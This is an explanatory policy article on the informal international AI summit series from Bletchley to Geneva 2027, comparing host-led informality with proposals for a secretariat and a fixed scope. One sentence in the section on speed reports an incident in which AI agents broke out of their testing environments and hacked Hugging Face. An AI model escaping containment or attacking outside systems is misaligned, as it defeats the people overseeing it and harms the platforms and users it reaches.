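# International AI summits without a fixed mandate: continuity, accountability and overlap with other forums

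## How the AI summits are organised

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments have discussed artificial intelligence roughly once a year since 2023. Heads of government and ministers attend them, along with company executives, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom convened the first summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. South Korea, France and India have since hosted one each, and Switzerland is preparing the fifth for June 2027 in Geneva. (The AI for Good summit, which also meets in Geneva, is a different event. It belongs to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.)

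No treaty or founding decision set up the AI summit series. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) call it "an improvised sequence of summits". Their policy memo came out of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, after a workshop with organisers of the earlier meetings. The country hosting the next meeting chooses its theme, guests and intended results. Some people would keep this arrangement, others would add a permanent staff and a fixed subject, and others would move the work into the United Nations and other standing bodies.

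### The five summits

Every summit so far has ended with a declaration, a political text that governments endorse but that does not legally bind them. The first was the Bletchley Declaration. A commitment is a narrower statement, in which a government or company says it will do a particular thing. At Seoul, for example, AI companies promised to present their plans for managing risk by the Paris summit. A declaration can contain commitments, but many of its sentences only recognise a problem or welcome an initiative.

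| Summit | Date | Host | Governments behind the text | Text adopted | Next host announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration | South Korea, then France |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | France |
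| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; 61 countries by a later count | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | India |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Five days from 16 February 2026 | India | 90 countries and the EU | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Switzerland (2027), United Arab Emirates (2028) |
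| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | To come | To come | United Arab Emirates |

The figures for governments count the countries that signed a summit's text, not those that attended. People from more than 100 countries took part in Paris, according to the statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but only 58 countries are listed as signatories. The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025) that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Both signed the New Delhi text a year later.

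The governments at Bletchley recognised that "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, might do serious or even catastrophic harm, and they resolved to study the risks together (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In Seoul, leaders added innovation and inclusivity to safety as connected goals. The Paris signatories prioritised access, jobs and sustainability. In New Delhi, governments issued a declaration taking note of voluntary platforms and guidelines for spreading the use of AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

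### Geneva 2027

Switzerland makes the decisions about the next summit, to be held in Geneva in 2027. On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, set the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. At the same meeting it appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as Delegate to coordinate the work. The Council's announcement, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The federal department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, working with the departments for foreign affairs and economic affairs.

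Gianotti's job is to position the summit, bring in senior people and prompt ideas for its results. The theme is settled, but *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office (BAKOM), adds that the framework should stay open enough to take in new developments, so much of the substance is still undecided.

The host even chose the summit's name. In June 2026, Swiss officials told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that they had settled on "Geneva AI Summit" because it suited the ideals of inclusivity and neutrality.

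Switzerland's stated aims for the summit vary somewhat with the audience. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, announced the dates in July 2026 at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named the participation of everyone, including developing countries, as one of the questions Switzerland wants to press. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that in September he told a digital industry forum in Bern that he was confident of success despite a rather small budget, and that the main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. The two aims are compatible, but the host has a domestic audience as well as a foreign one, and no other government approves how it balances them.

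### How a country becomes host

There is no fixed procedure. Velasco and colleagues describe the selection of hosts as ad hoc, and Switzerland's route to 2027 bears them out.

Rösti attended the Bletchley and Paris summits, and in Paris he said that Switzerland would like to host one. On 25 June 2025 the government announced that it intended to do so and told two departments to start preparing with India, the host at the time (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). In January 2026 it confirmed the plan and said it had secured the money. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) adds that a final decision would follow at the summit in Delhi. On 19 February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced from New Delhi that Geneva would host the summit.

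It is unclear who made the final decision to choose Geneva as host, or under what rule. The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi does not mention Geneva or any decision on a host. The choice seems to have required only a willing government and the cooperation of the sitting host.

The United Arab Emirates became the 2028 host in much the same way, through an announcement during the New Delhi summit. Its role in the 2027 Geneva summit is less clear. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), a text from the Emirati state news agency, describes the country as co-chair with Switzerland. Parmelin called it a "partner", as quoted in ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026), and the Federal Council's announcement of August 2026 does not mention the Emirates. The distinction matters because co-chairing has been the main link between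 successive hosts. The UK co-chaired the Seoul summit after hosting its own, and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting.

### Who pays and who invites

The host pays for the summit. In June 2025 the Swiss government assumed that its summit would cost the federal budget nothing extra, since existing funds, third parties and sponsors would cover it. To address concerns about sponsors' influence, the Federal Council has set a rule that financial contributions will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Switzerland, as host, will apply this rule itself.

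The host also decides whom to invite, and can limit some sessions to a smaller group. About 150 representatives attended the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the second day, a smaller group of governments met AI companies to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU in that group. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, is not among them. The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session in Seoul six months later, a virtual meeting that the South Korean president and the British prime minister hosted together. The Paris summit was much more open.

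Hosts also gather ideas by invitation. Switzerland asked ICT4Peace (2026), an organisation that works on technology and peace, to run a workshop on what Geneva should aim for, with 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society. The organisers also took written submissions through an open call and, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*, gave the Swiss government a report on the workshop and the submissions. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Outsiders can make suggestions in these ways, but the host decides what to do with them.

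### How governments agree a text

No rule determines who drafts a summit's declaration, but in practice the host's influence is easy to see. The New Delhi declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto and follows the seven "chakras", or pillars, that India had chosen for its summit. Governments see drafts beforehand, and the EU's member states received a revised version nine days before leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) reproduces that version, with a blank for the number of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of their names. The final declaration otherwise differs only in corrections of spelling and grammar, so any negotiation over the text had ended by the time member states received the draft, and only the signatories were added at the summit.

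Preparations for the Paris summit took longer. A working group on AI governance met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They wanted to find points of consensus and map the field. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sent to member states on 7 February 2025, contains a late draft of the summit statement that still had a sentence about that mapping. In the adopted text, a vaguer sentence about efforts in other international forums replaces it.

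EU member states opened a written procedure on 5 February to authorise the European Commission to endorse the Paris statement for the EU. They extended the deadline twice, and the procedure ended the next day with every delegation in favour. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which records the result, carries the abbreviation NBI, for non-binding instrument. Italy added a reservation that it would decide later whether to join the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, a project the statement launches, because it did not yet have enough details. A government can thus endorse a declaration without committing to every project in it.

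Governments can also sign a summit's declaration after the summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that the New Delhi declaration had been joined by 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026 and by 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala were added.

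### What happens to the text afterwards

The summit hosts publish the declarations, and other governments copy them. Nobody keeps a common register of who has signed what, and the copies now differ. The list at India's foreign ministry has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The copy in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026) has 89, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, although both pages belong to the same government. For Paris, the Canadian list has 58 countries, while the website Climate Action later counted 61. The most likely explanation in both cases is that someone copied the text early and never updated it. This is a small failing, but a researcher who wants to know whether a country endorsed a text has to compare versions and guess which is newest.

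The Seoul texts first appeared on the British government's website, not a Korean one, and the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints them from there. The British page, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), now has a notice that it dates from the Sunak Conservative government of 2022 to 2024. The notice suits a national policy paper better than a text that ten countries and the EU agreed on.

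Geneva has a new website of its own, with a newsletter, a timeline and a list of common questions.

### What the series does without

A forum's mandate is its agreed authority to deal with certain matters and pursue certain aims, usually set out in a founding text. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has one, for example, because UN member states provided for the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The AI summits have no such charter. The closest thing is a phrase in the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories resolved to work through existing forums and other initiatives, "including future international AI Safety Summits", and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. In Seoul, leaders looked forward to the next summit, in France. The Paris signatories named four other events at which to follow up their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and the AI for Good summit,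 but did not mention the next summit in India, although India was co-chairing the Paris meeting. The New Delhi declaration does not mention a next summit.

A forum's scope is the range of subjects it deals with. Velasco and colleagues give the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers substances that deplete the ozone layer, as a model. The summits have put very little about their scope in writing. A footnote in the Paris draft limits the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits", which suggests that this limit was already customary. The copy on the Canadian prime minister's website does not have the footnote.

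The summits have no membership either, so countries can endorse one summit's text and not another's. China endorsed the Bletchley text, appears on neither of the Seoul texts, and endorsed those from Paris and New Delhi. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, did not sign in Paris, and signed again in New Delhi.

A secretariat is a permanent staff that keeps a forum's records, prepares its meetings and follows up its decisions. The Council of the European Union has one, which circulated the Paris and New Delhi drafts to member states and recorded the minute the vote ended. For the summits, officials of the host country do this work while their country is host. Velasco and colleagues warn that such light coordination can lead to irregular record-keeping and a loss of knowledge between hosts. They do not treat a full secretariat as the obvious solution, because it costs money and may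 reduce the flexibility that attracted governments.

Nor is there a common budget. Countries pay no dues, and what a summit can afford depends on what its host can raise.

Each host sets the agenda for its own summit only. Britain published its five objectives about two months before the Bletchley summit, and Switzerland settled its theme about ten months before the Geneva summit, but neither plan covers later meetings. The G20, the group of large economies, maintains continuity through a troika, in which the past, present and next hosts coordinate. The AI summits have had co-chairs by private arrangement, but nothing obliges the United Arab Emirates to take up in 2028 whatever Geneva leaves unfinished.

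No government has to report on what it has done. The closest thing to such a duty is in the annex to the Seoul Declaration, where the leaders "intend" to coordinate their work on the science of AI safety and, among other things, to "report progress". They did not say who would receive the reports or when.

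## The case for keeping the summits informal and led by their hosts

Governments often choose to meet without a charter, staff or a duty to report, although the lack of these can make the AI summits look half-finished. In *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, Manulak and Snidal count more than 140 informal intergovernmental organisations, up from 27 in 1990. Over the same period, the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340.

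An informal intergovernmental organisation is a group of governments that meets regularly without a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. The G7 and the G20, both decades old, are examples. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) explain that such groups appeal to governments because they allow them to organise internationally "without sacrificing autonomy to a supranational entity".

### What governments save and what they lose

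Vabulas and Snidal set out the theory earlier, in *Organization without delegation* (2013). To delegate is to give a separate body the authority to act. Governments can still make decisions together without delegating, and Abbott and Biersteker (2024) treat this as a separate matter in *Soft Pooling*. They use the term "soft pooling" for joint decisions that neither create legal obligations nor hand authority to anyone. Ninety governments made such a decision when they endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

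A non-binding text is quicker to agree because negotiators do not have to foresee every circumstance in which it might apply, and no parliament has to ratify it. EU member states needed only about a day to authorise the European Commission to endorse the Paris statement.

Informality also lets governments keep control of information. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011), a draft of the later article, gives the example of a conference call that G20 governments held in August 2011 about falling markets, with no public announcement, formal agenda or published minutes. Governments can also use this freedom to include more people. The AI summits have had both a closed session on testing, at Bletchley, and a working group open to companies, before Paris.

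An informal meeting can also prepare work for a formal body. The G8 discussed cyber security in 2011, when no other institution was the obvious place to discuss it, and AI was in much the same position in 2023. Velasco and colleagues say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the first two summits. Because the EU has enforcement powers, this answers part of the complaint that the summits cannot enforce anything.

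Governments in an informal organisation give up independent monitoring. They can share information, write joint reports and settle on a common approach, but nobody can penalise a government that breaks a promise, although its reputation may suffer. Vabulas and Snidal add, following the political scientist Charles Lipson, that governments can easily abandon informal arrangements. Without ratification, governments also miss a debate at home that might have won support for the promise and put pressure on them to keep it.

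The theory therefore supports informality only for problems where a government gains little by cheating, where cheating does not hurt others, or where governments would refuse outside scrutiny anyway. This makes the case for informality much stronger for summits where governments exchange information or agree on joint research into AI risks than for summits where they promise restraint. If governments agreed to limit the development of dangerous systems, one that quietly ignored the limit might gain an advantage while everyone else shared the risk.

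The spread of informal bodies also does not prove that they work. Roger (2016) warns in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that many of them may be poorly matched to the problems they face. Governments may have chosen the informal form because it suited them.

The AI summits are informal even by these standards. They are closer to a series of conferences, since each host draws up its own guest list. In a note to the 2013 article, Vabulas and Snidal exclude such series from their definition of informal organisations because attendees are guests, not members, but add that a series may become an informal organisation as it gains structure.

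A fixed membership helps informal forums act quickly, and speed is supposed to be one of their main benefits. G20 governments could arrange a call within days because everyone knew who belonged. The AI summits have no membership list and no one to arrange a call. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The New Delhi summit had taken place five months earlier, and the Geneva summit was eleven months away. In September France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council has a charter and fixed members, and it could meet when a member saw a need.

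The Bletchley signatories did not say in their declaration why the series should have no mandate. Velasco and colleagues come closest to explaining it, concluding that the flexible format encouraged governments to take part. Duncan Snidal co-wrote both the theory and their memo, which nonetheless recommends adding a small semi-permanent team. Applied to AI, the theory supports four arguments for leaving the summits as they are, some stronger than others.

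### Rivals can attend without being bound

The United States and China have both kept taking part in the summits while disagreeing with parts of them. China has endorsed a text at every summit except Seoul, which it attended without signing the declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* says the reason is unclear but suggests that China may have been reluctant to join arrangements it considered Western-centric.

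The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris, but it sent a delegation to New Delhi under Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact, though he doubted that it was much more than cosmetic, and he criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its atmosphere of fear. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States still signed the summit's declaration. It would probably have stayed away if the summit had been a body with binding rules.

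Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in China and does not include the United States. On 2 September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies, as the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports. The United States and China both accepted the informal group's text, but only China joined the chartered organisation. The comparison is rough, because China had sponsored the new organisation, and the G20 ministers agreed on such things as pro-innovation policy and workforce development, which are easier to accept than limits.

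Attendance is also a weak signal of a government's commitment, because a government may come knowing that nothing will be required of it afterwards. Taking part must still have some consequences, or the United States would have had no reason to withhold its signature in Paris.

China and the United States will do more than attend summits when the terms suit them. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The agreement is narrow, has few published details and includes no third country. It suggests that these governments are willing to cooperate but avoid answering to a large group.

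Encouraging attendance is a good reason to keep declarations non-binding, but it does little to justify having no staff, because an office that only kept records and arranged meetings would not bind anyone either.

### Hosts invest in summits they can shape

Heads of government have more reason to work on a summit that reflects their own country's priorities. Velasco and colleagues argue that the freedom to shape the meeting has brought political commitment at the highest level. The visible involvement of a president or prime minister gives the summit prestige, which the leader's negotiators (known as sherpas) can use to obtain promises from other governments and from companies. Too many rules would make it harder for a host to fit the summit to its national interests and industries, and might deter other participants.

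Hosts may put more effort into a summit when they set its agenda. Switzerland is paying for the event, has recruited a former head of CERN and wants to attract investment in AI projects. It might have done less for an agenda that someone else had written. But G7 and G20 hosts also spend money and effort on meetings whose agendas they partly inherit, so complete freedom does not seem necessary.

The AI summits themselves provide little evidence that the informal, host-led format works. Velasco and colleagues concede that the summits' early success may be partly due to the determination of the British and French leaders, in which case the format deserves less of the credit. An energetic host also does not always attract other national leaders. Brookings notes that most countries at the Seoul summit sent ministers instead.

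How well host leadership works also depends largely on the host. The first hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI that later ones may lack, and a host that sets the agenda with little outside input may serve only its own interests. The argument for host leadership is a good reason to let hosts shape part of the summit, but not all of it.

### A fixed scope would age quickly

AI changes faster than governments usually negotiate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

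The New Delhi summit of February 2026 and the Geneva summit of June 2027 are 16 months apart. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, or about 4.4 times between the two summits. By the Geneva summit, the best models could therefore handle tasks about 22 times as long as those they could handle during the New Delhi summit. If the doubling time were twice as long, the factor would be a little under five.

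A list of topics that governments agreed in New Delhi and could change only by common consent might therefore be badly out of date by the Geneva summit. Brookings similarly recommends assessing AI risks in a more iterative and perhaps less formal way than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, because climate change moves slowly compared with AI.

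But METR measures what AI can do, mostly in software, not how quickly the subjects of diplomacy change. At Bletchley in 2023, governments were already discussing how to test dangerous models, and they still need to. The summits' scope can also change with the technology. Velasco and colleagues define advanced AI as systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available, so new models fall within the definition as they appear. They would pair this subject with a multi-year roadmap, which a committee would regularly update with experts' help. The agenda could then change without each host having to invent a new one.

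A host's plans for a summit can also become outdated before it takes place. At METR's rate, the ten months between Switzerland's choice of theme and its summit are long enough for almost three doublings, or about a sevenfold increase. The Swiss government evidently anticipated this problem and chose the open framework that BAKOM describes. Its theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", is broad enough to stay relevant through almost any development, but it does little to settle what governments will discuss.

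The remaining advantage of a host-led summit is that the host can change course on its own. If something important happens in the spring of 2027, Switzerland can rewrite its programme in a week, while a committee of governments would have to agree on the change. But the reply to the argument is strong, and the pace of AI is a better reason to avoid a detailed list of topics than to avoid a defined subject.

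### A charter would need governments that reject one

The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and its government has consistently opposed international control of AI since 2025. Axios (2025) quotes Kratsios as telling the Security Council in September of that year that the United States totally rejected all "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The summary in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* has "in" instead of "and", which would make the objection slightly narrower. His speech in New Delhi five months later made clear that he meant the broader objection.

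The US position hardened in 2026. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Three weeks later President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN that week to ask for oversight (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). But on 23 September Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He also saw no grounds for a pause in development or for new structures of global governance, according to the Turkish state news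 agency Anadolu Ajansı (*ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance must be local because it has to serve particular people, that bureaucracy and central control would hold back adoption, and that policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries.

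China, by contrast, has steadily supported a larger role for international bodies, at Bletchley and Paris as well as at the UN, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. A charter strong enough to satisfy China would probably drive away the United States, and the two would have to agree on the summits' purpose before anyone could write one. At present, both can attend without that agreement. This is the strongest of the four arguments because it rests on what governments have said they will refuse, not on a guess about how they might behave.

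American officials object to control but leave room for some cooperation. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in working with allies on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A short text that set the summits' subject and assigned someone to keep records would give no one authority over American companies. Washington might still refuse such a text, given what it has asked of the G20, but its stated position would not require it to.

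Other governments could also go ahead without the United States, as the 29 signatories in Shanghai did. They would then have a charter without the involvement of the country where companies develop many of the most capable systems, which is a serious drawback for a summit on those systems.

American policy can also change. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and led a UN resolution on AI. But President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the Geneva summit and the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates will both take place under an administration that has ruled out global governance of AI. Any charter adopted before then would need terms this administration would sign, or would have to go without its signature.

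## The case for a secretariat and a fixed scope

In January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues wrote the most detailed plan for giving the summits a structure. They wrote it for the governments and companies that would shape later meetings. They wanted governments to settle on one main subject and keep a small staff in place from host to host, but did not call for a treaty. They also explained how to choose hosts and plan agendas years ahead.

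Some of the thirty authors had first-hand knowledge of the summits. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on Bletchley and was one of its chief negotiators for Seoul. Two others worked at Google DeepMind, and five worked for organisations in China. The group added a note that authorship did not imply agreement with every recommendation, and a few of the recommendations do not fit together well.

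### The argument for one subject

Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued for a narrow scope on practical grounds. Ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum, UNESCO's meeting on AI ethics and the AI for Good summit to attend, so they will skip a summit that offers nothing distinctive. A leader who comes for a day or two also cannot follow several subjects properly. The Paris summit had five workstreams, with safety as one part of the stream on trust. After a summit with a broad agenda, the next host inherits promises on unrelated topics and may not have the budget to continue them all.

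Velasco proposed that the summits deal mainly with advanced AI, which no other major forum had made its main subject, and plan their agenda around the AI safety institutes. These are government bodies that test the most capable models and study their risks. The institutes would supply expertise, and the summits could help them agree on common tests and research priorities. Companies and civil society groups would take part too. Velasco thinks a forum centred on governments, such as the G7, could not have obtained the promises AI companies made in Seoul. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* also asked for a focused scope, and pointed out that no other AI forum had involved both the United States and China from the start.

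The Paris and New Delhi summits covered much more ground than Bletchley, yet many more countries endorsed their texts, and heads of state and senior executives still came to hear the Indian prime minister speak. A broad agenda evidently does not keep important people away, so that part of the argument is weaker than it was. The argument that a broad agenda limits what they can get done in two days is harder to dismiss.

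Velasco and colleagues set out three possible scopes. The narrowest is the safety of advanced AI, the subject at Bletchley. It would let governments concentrate on serious risks, but it might look like a preoccupation with danger. A wider scope would add the benefits of advanced AI, such as faster scientific discovery and fairer access to the technology, as the hosts did in Seoul. The widest covers all AI, as in Paris. A summit on advanced AI could, for example, discuss how the most capable systems might make disinformation worse, whereas a summit on all AI would have to discuss disinformation in general and would soon be arguing about social media regulation with a much larger group of companies.

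### Two tracks

One proposal is to split the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks and how far national rules should converge. A core group of countries would decide its agenda and conclusions. The leading AI companies would join them, as observers if governments wanted to keep full membership for themselves. Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest. A much wider group of countries could attend, and the host would set the programme. Governments would focus any political declaration on Track 1.

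Bletchley already worked a little like this, with its smaller session on testing. But that group dealt with a fairly technical question, and all the participating governments endorsed the declaration. Under the proposal, the small group would produce the main political text, so its membership would matter much more.

### A staff between summits

Velasco and colleagues compare three ways of staffing the series. The first is the present arrangement, in which the host provides light coordination, as G7 countries also do. It is cheap but becomes harder as more countries take part.

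The most formal option is a secretariat with its own money, staff and decision-making, often inside an existing international organisation. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, provides one for the Global Partnership on AI. A secretariat could track promises between summits and would not answer to any one host. But governments would first have to negotiate its funding and location. China does not belong to the OECD and might not trust one housed there. Whoever houses the staff may also gain some influence over them.

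The authors prefer a hybrid in which a small unit stays on for several summits and each host adds its own staff. The unit could grow if the summits did. Their example is the OECD's support for the G20, which they admit is controversial. They leave open who would employ and fund the unit. Outsiders have begun to fill the gap. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* promises that the organisation will track progress on past and future summit commitments.

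Setting up a secretariat for the AI summits now would reverse the usual order, in which governments create the institution before the meetings begin. On climate change, governments agreed a convention, which established the secretariat that now organises the yearly conferences. The founding documents settled the subject and the rules before the first conference. The AI summits began without an institution, so governments would have to build one from the existing meetings.

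Having no fixed mandate let governments start the summits quickly and cheaply, without a long argument about their purpose. The paper warns that this argument may be more complicated when it comes. In 2023 a founding text would have needed the consent of the 28 countries and the EU that met at Bletchley to discuss one subject. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and each of them might now expect a say in a founding text.

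### Choosing hosts and planning ahead

Velasco and her co-authors considered four ways to choose hosts: a fixed rotation like the G7's, competitive bidding like that for the climate conferences, rotation among regions, and joint hosting. They combined bidding with regional rotation. When a region's turn came, the core countries in that region could bid, and the core group would choose among them two years before the summit.

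For a summit in 2030, for example, the core group would pick the host in 2028. The new host would then work with its predecessors in a troika like the G20's. Their shared agenda would be modelled on the EU's practice, in which three countries that hold the Council presidency in succession agree an 18-month programme. A steering committee of core countries would look after the multi-year roadmap.

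Between the 2029 and 2030 summits, ministers and technical specialists from the core group would meet to check progress on earlier promises and discuss a report on the state of the science. At the 2030 summit, the core group would follow the committee's agenda on advanced AI, and the host would run the public-interest track largely as it liked. The permanent staff would keep the records and brief the next host.

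Velasco and colleagues say that hosts keep final authority over what their summit delivers. The committee could put an agreement on testing dangerous models at the top of the agenda, and the host could still decline to make it one of the summit's results. That may keep hosts enthusiastic, but it weakens the design because the roadmap would only be advisory.

### What governments have adopted so far

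In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues published an update subtitled *One Year Later*. Ten of its fourteen authors had worked on the original. None of the original's five authors from Chinese organisations signed the update, which may mean nothing, but the plan depends on China's cooperation. Velasco and colleagues welcomed the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi and the announcement of hosts through 2028, but thought that informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat still limited the summits' long-term effect. They renewed their case for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and extra technical meetings.

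Governments also did not keep to the recommended subject. The New Delhi declaration does not mention frontier AI, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The table compares the original recommendations with what has happened since.

| Recommendation of January 2025 | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep advanced AI as the core subject | Not followed in New Delhi; Geneva's theme covers AI in general |
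| Keep a small staff in place between summits | Not adopted |
| Divide the summit into two tracks | Not adopted |
| Plan through a troika and a multi-year agenda | Not adopted; each host sets its own agenda |
| Choose hosts two years ahead, by bidding and regional rotation | Partly; hosts announced through 2028, but by their own offer |
| Hold a summit every year, with a technical meeting in between | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva; the authors are still asking for the technical meetings |
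| Engage regularly with the UN and the safety institutes | Some contact with the UN; Switzerland announced its dates at the UN's Global Dialogue |

Governments have come closest to the plan on hosting, but even that is less settled than it looks. On 6 May, well after the Emirati announcement about hosting in 2028, Swiss officials told an online workshop that the Emirates and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting future summits, according to *Collective Stewardship* (2026), by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Because nobody has the job of confirming a host, the weight of an announcement depends on how other governments treat it.

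The gap between summits has also grown each time, from about six months to nine, twelve and now sixteen. At the same workshop, the Swiss officials said they were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating other forums, so at least one host has taken up the general idea.

### The case from civil society

Groups outside government want more structure for their own reasons. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that without a framework, civil society is left reacting to whatever each host decides. To influence a summit, an organisation has to find money, apply for visas and agree a position with its allies, which takes many months. Switzerland gave ten months' notice of its theme, but another host might give less.

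They also object that hosts decide who gets heard. India did more than previous hosts to include outsiders: it set up working groups, put civil society sessions on the main programme and let the public in. But civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. The terms of inclusion, Hickok and her co-authors write, "weren't negotiated; they were granted." They describe a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but seldom let them help set the agenda or make decisions. The Paris summit shows that attendance can be weak evidence of influence. Civil society was due to supply a third of the participants, according to *Civil society*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site, yet Hickok and her co-authors found that access to the main summit was restricted and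 that the working groups' influence varied.

The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, written with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, calls for a published calendar of consultations, a public archive of written submissions and an explanation of how these affected the outcome. It also recommends working groups or committees through which outsiders can help draft the agenda and the final text, help with visas and travel, and clarity about how governments will choose future hosts. The participants in the May workshop asked for a formal part in setting the agenda but did not want a new bureaucracy.

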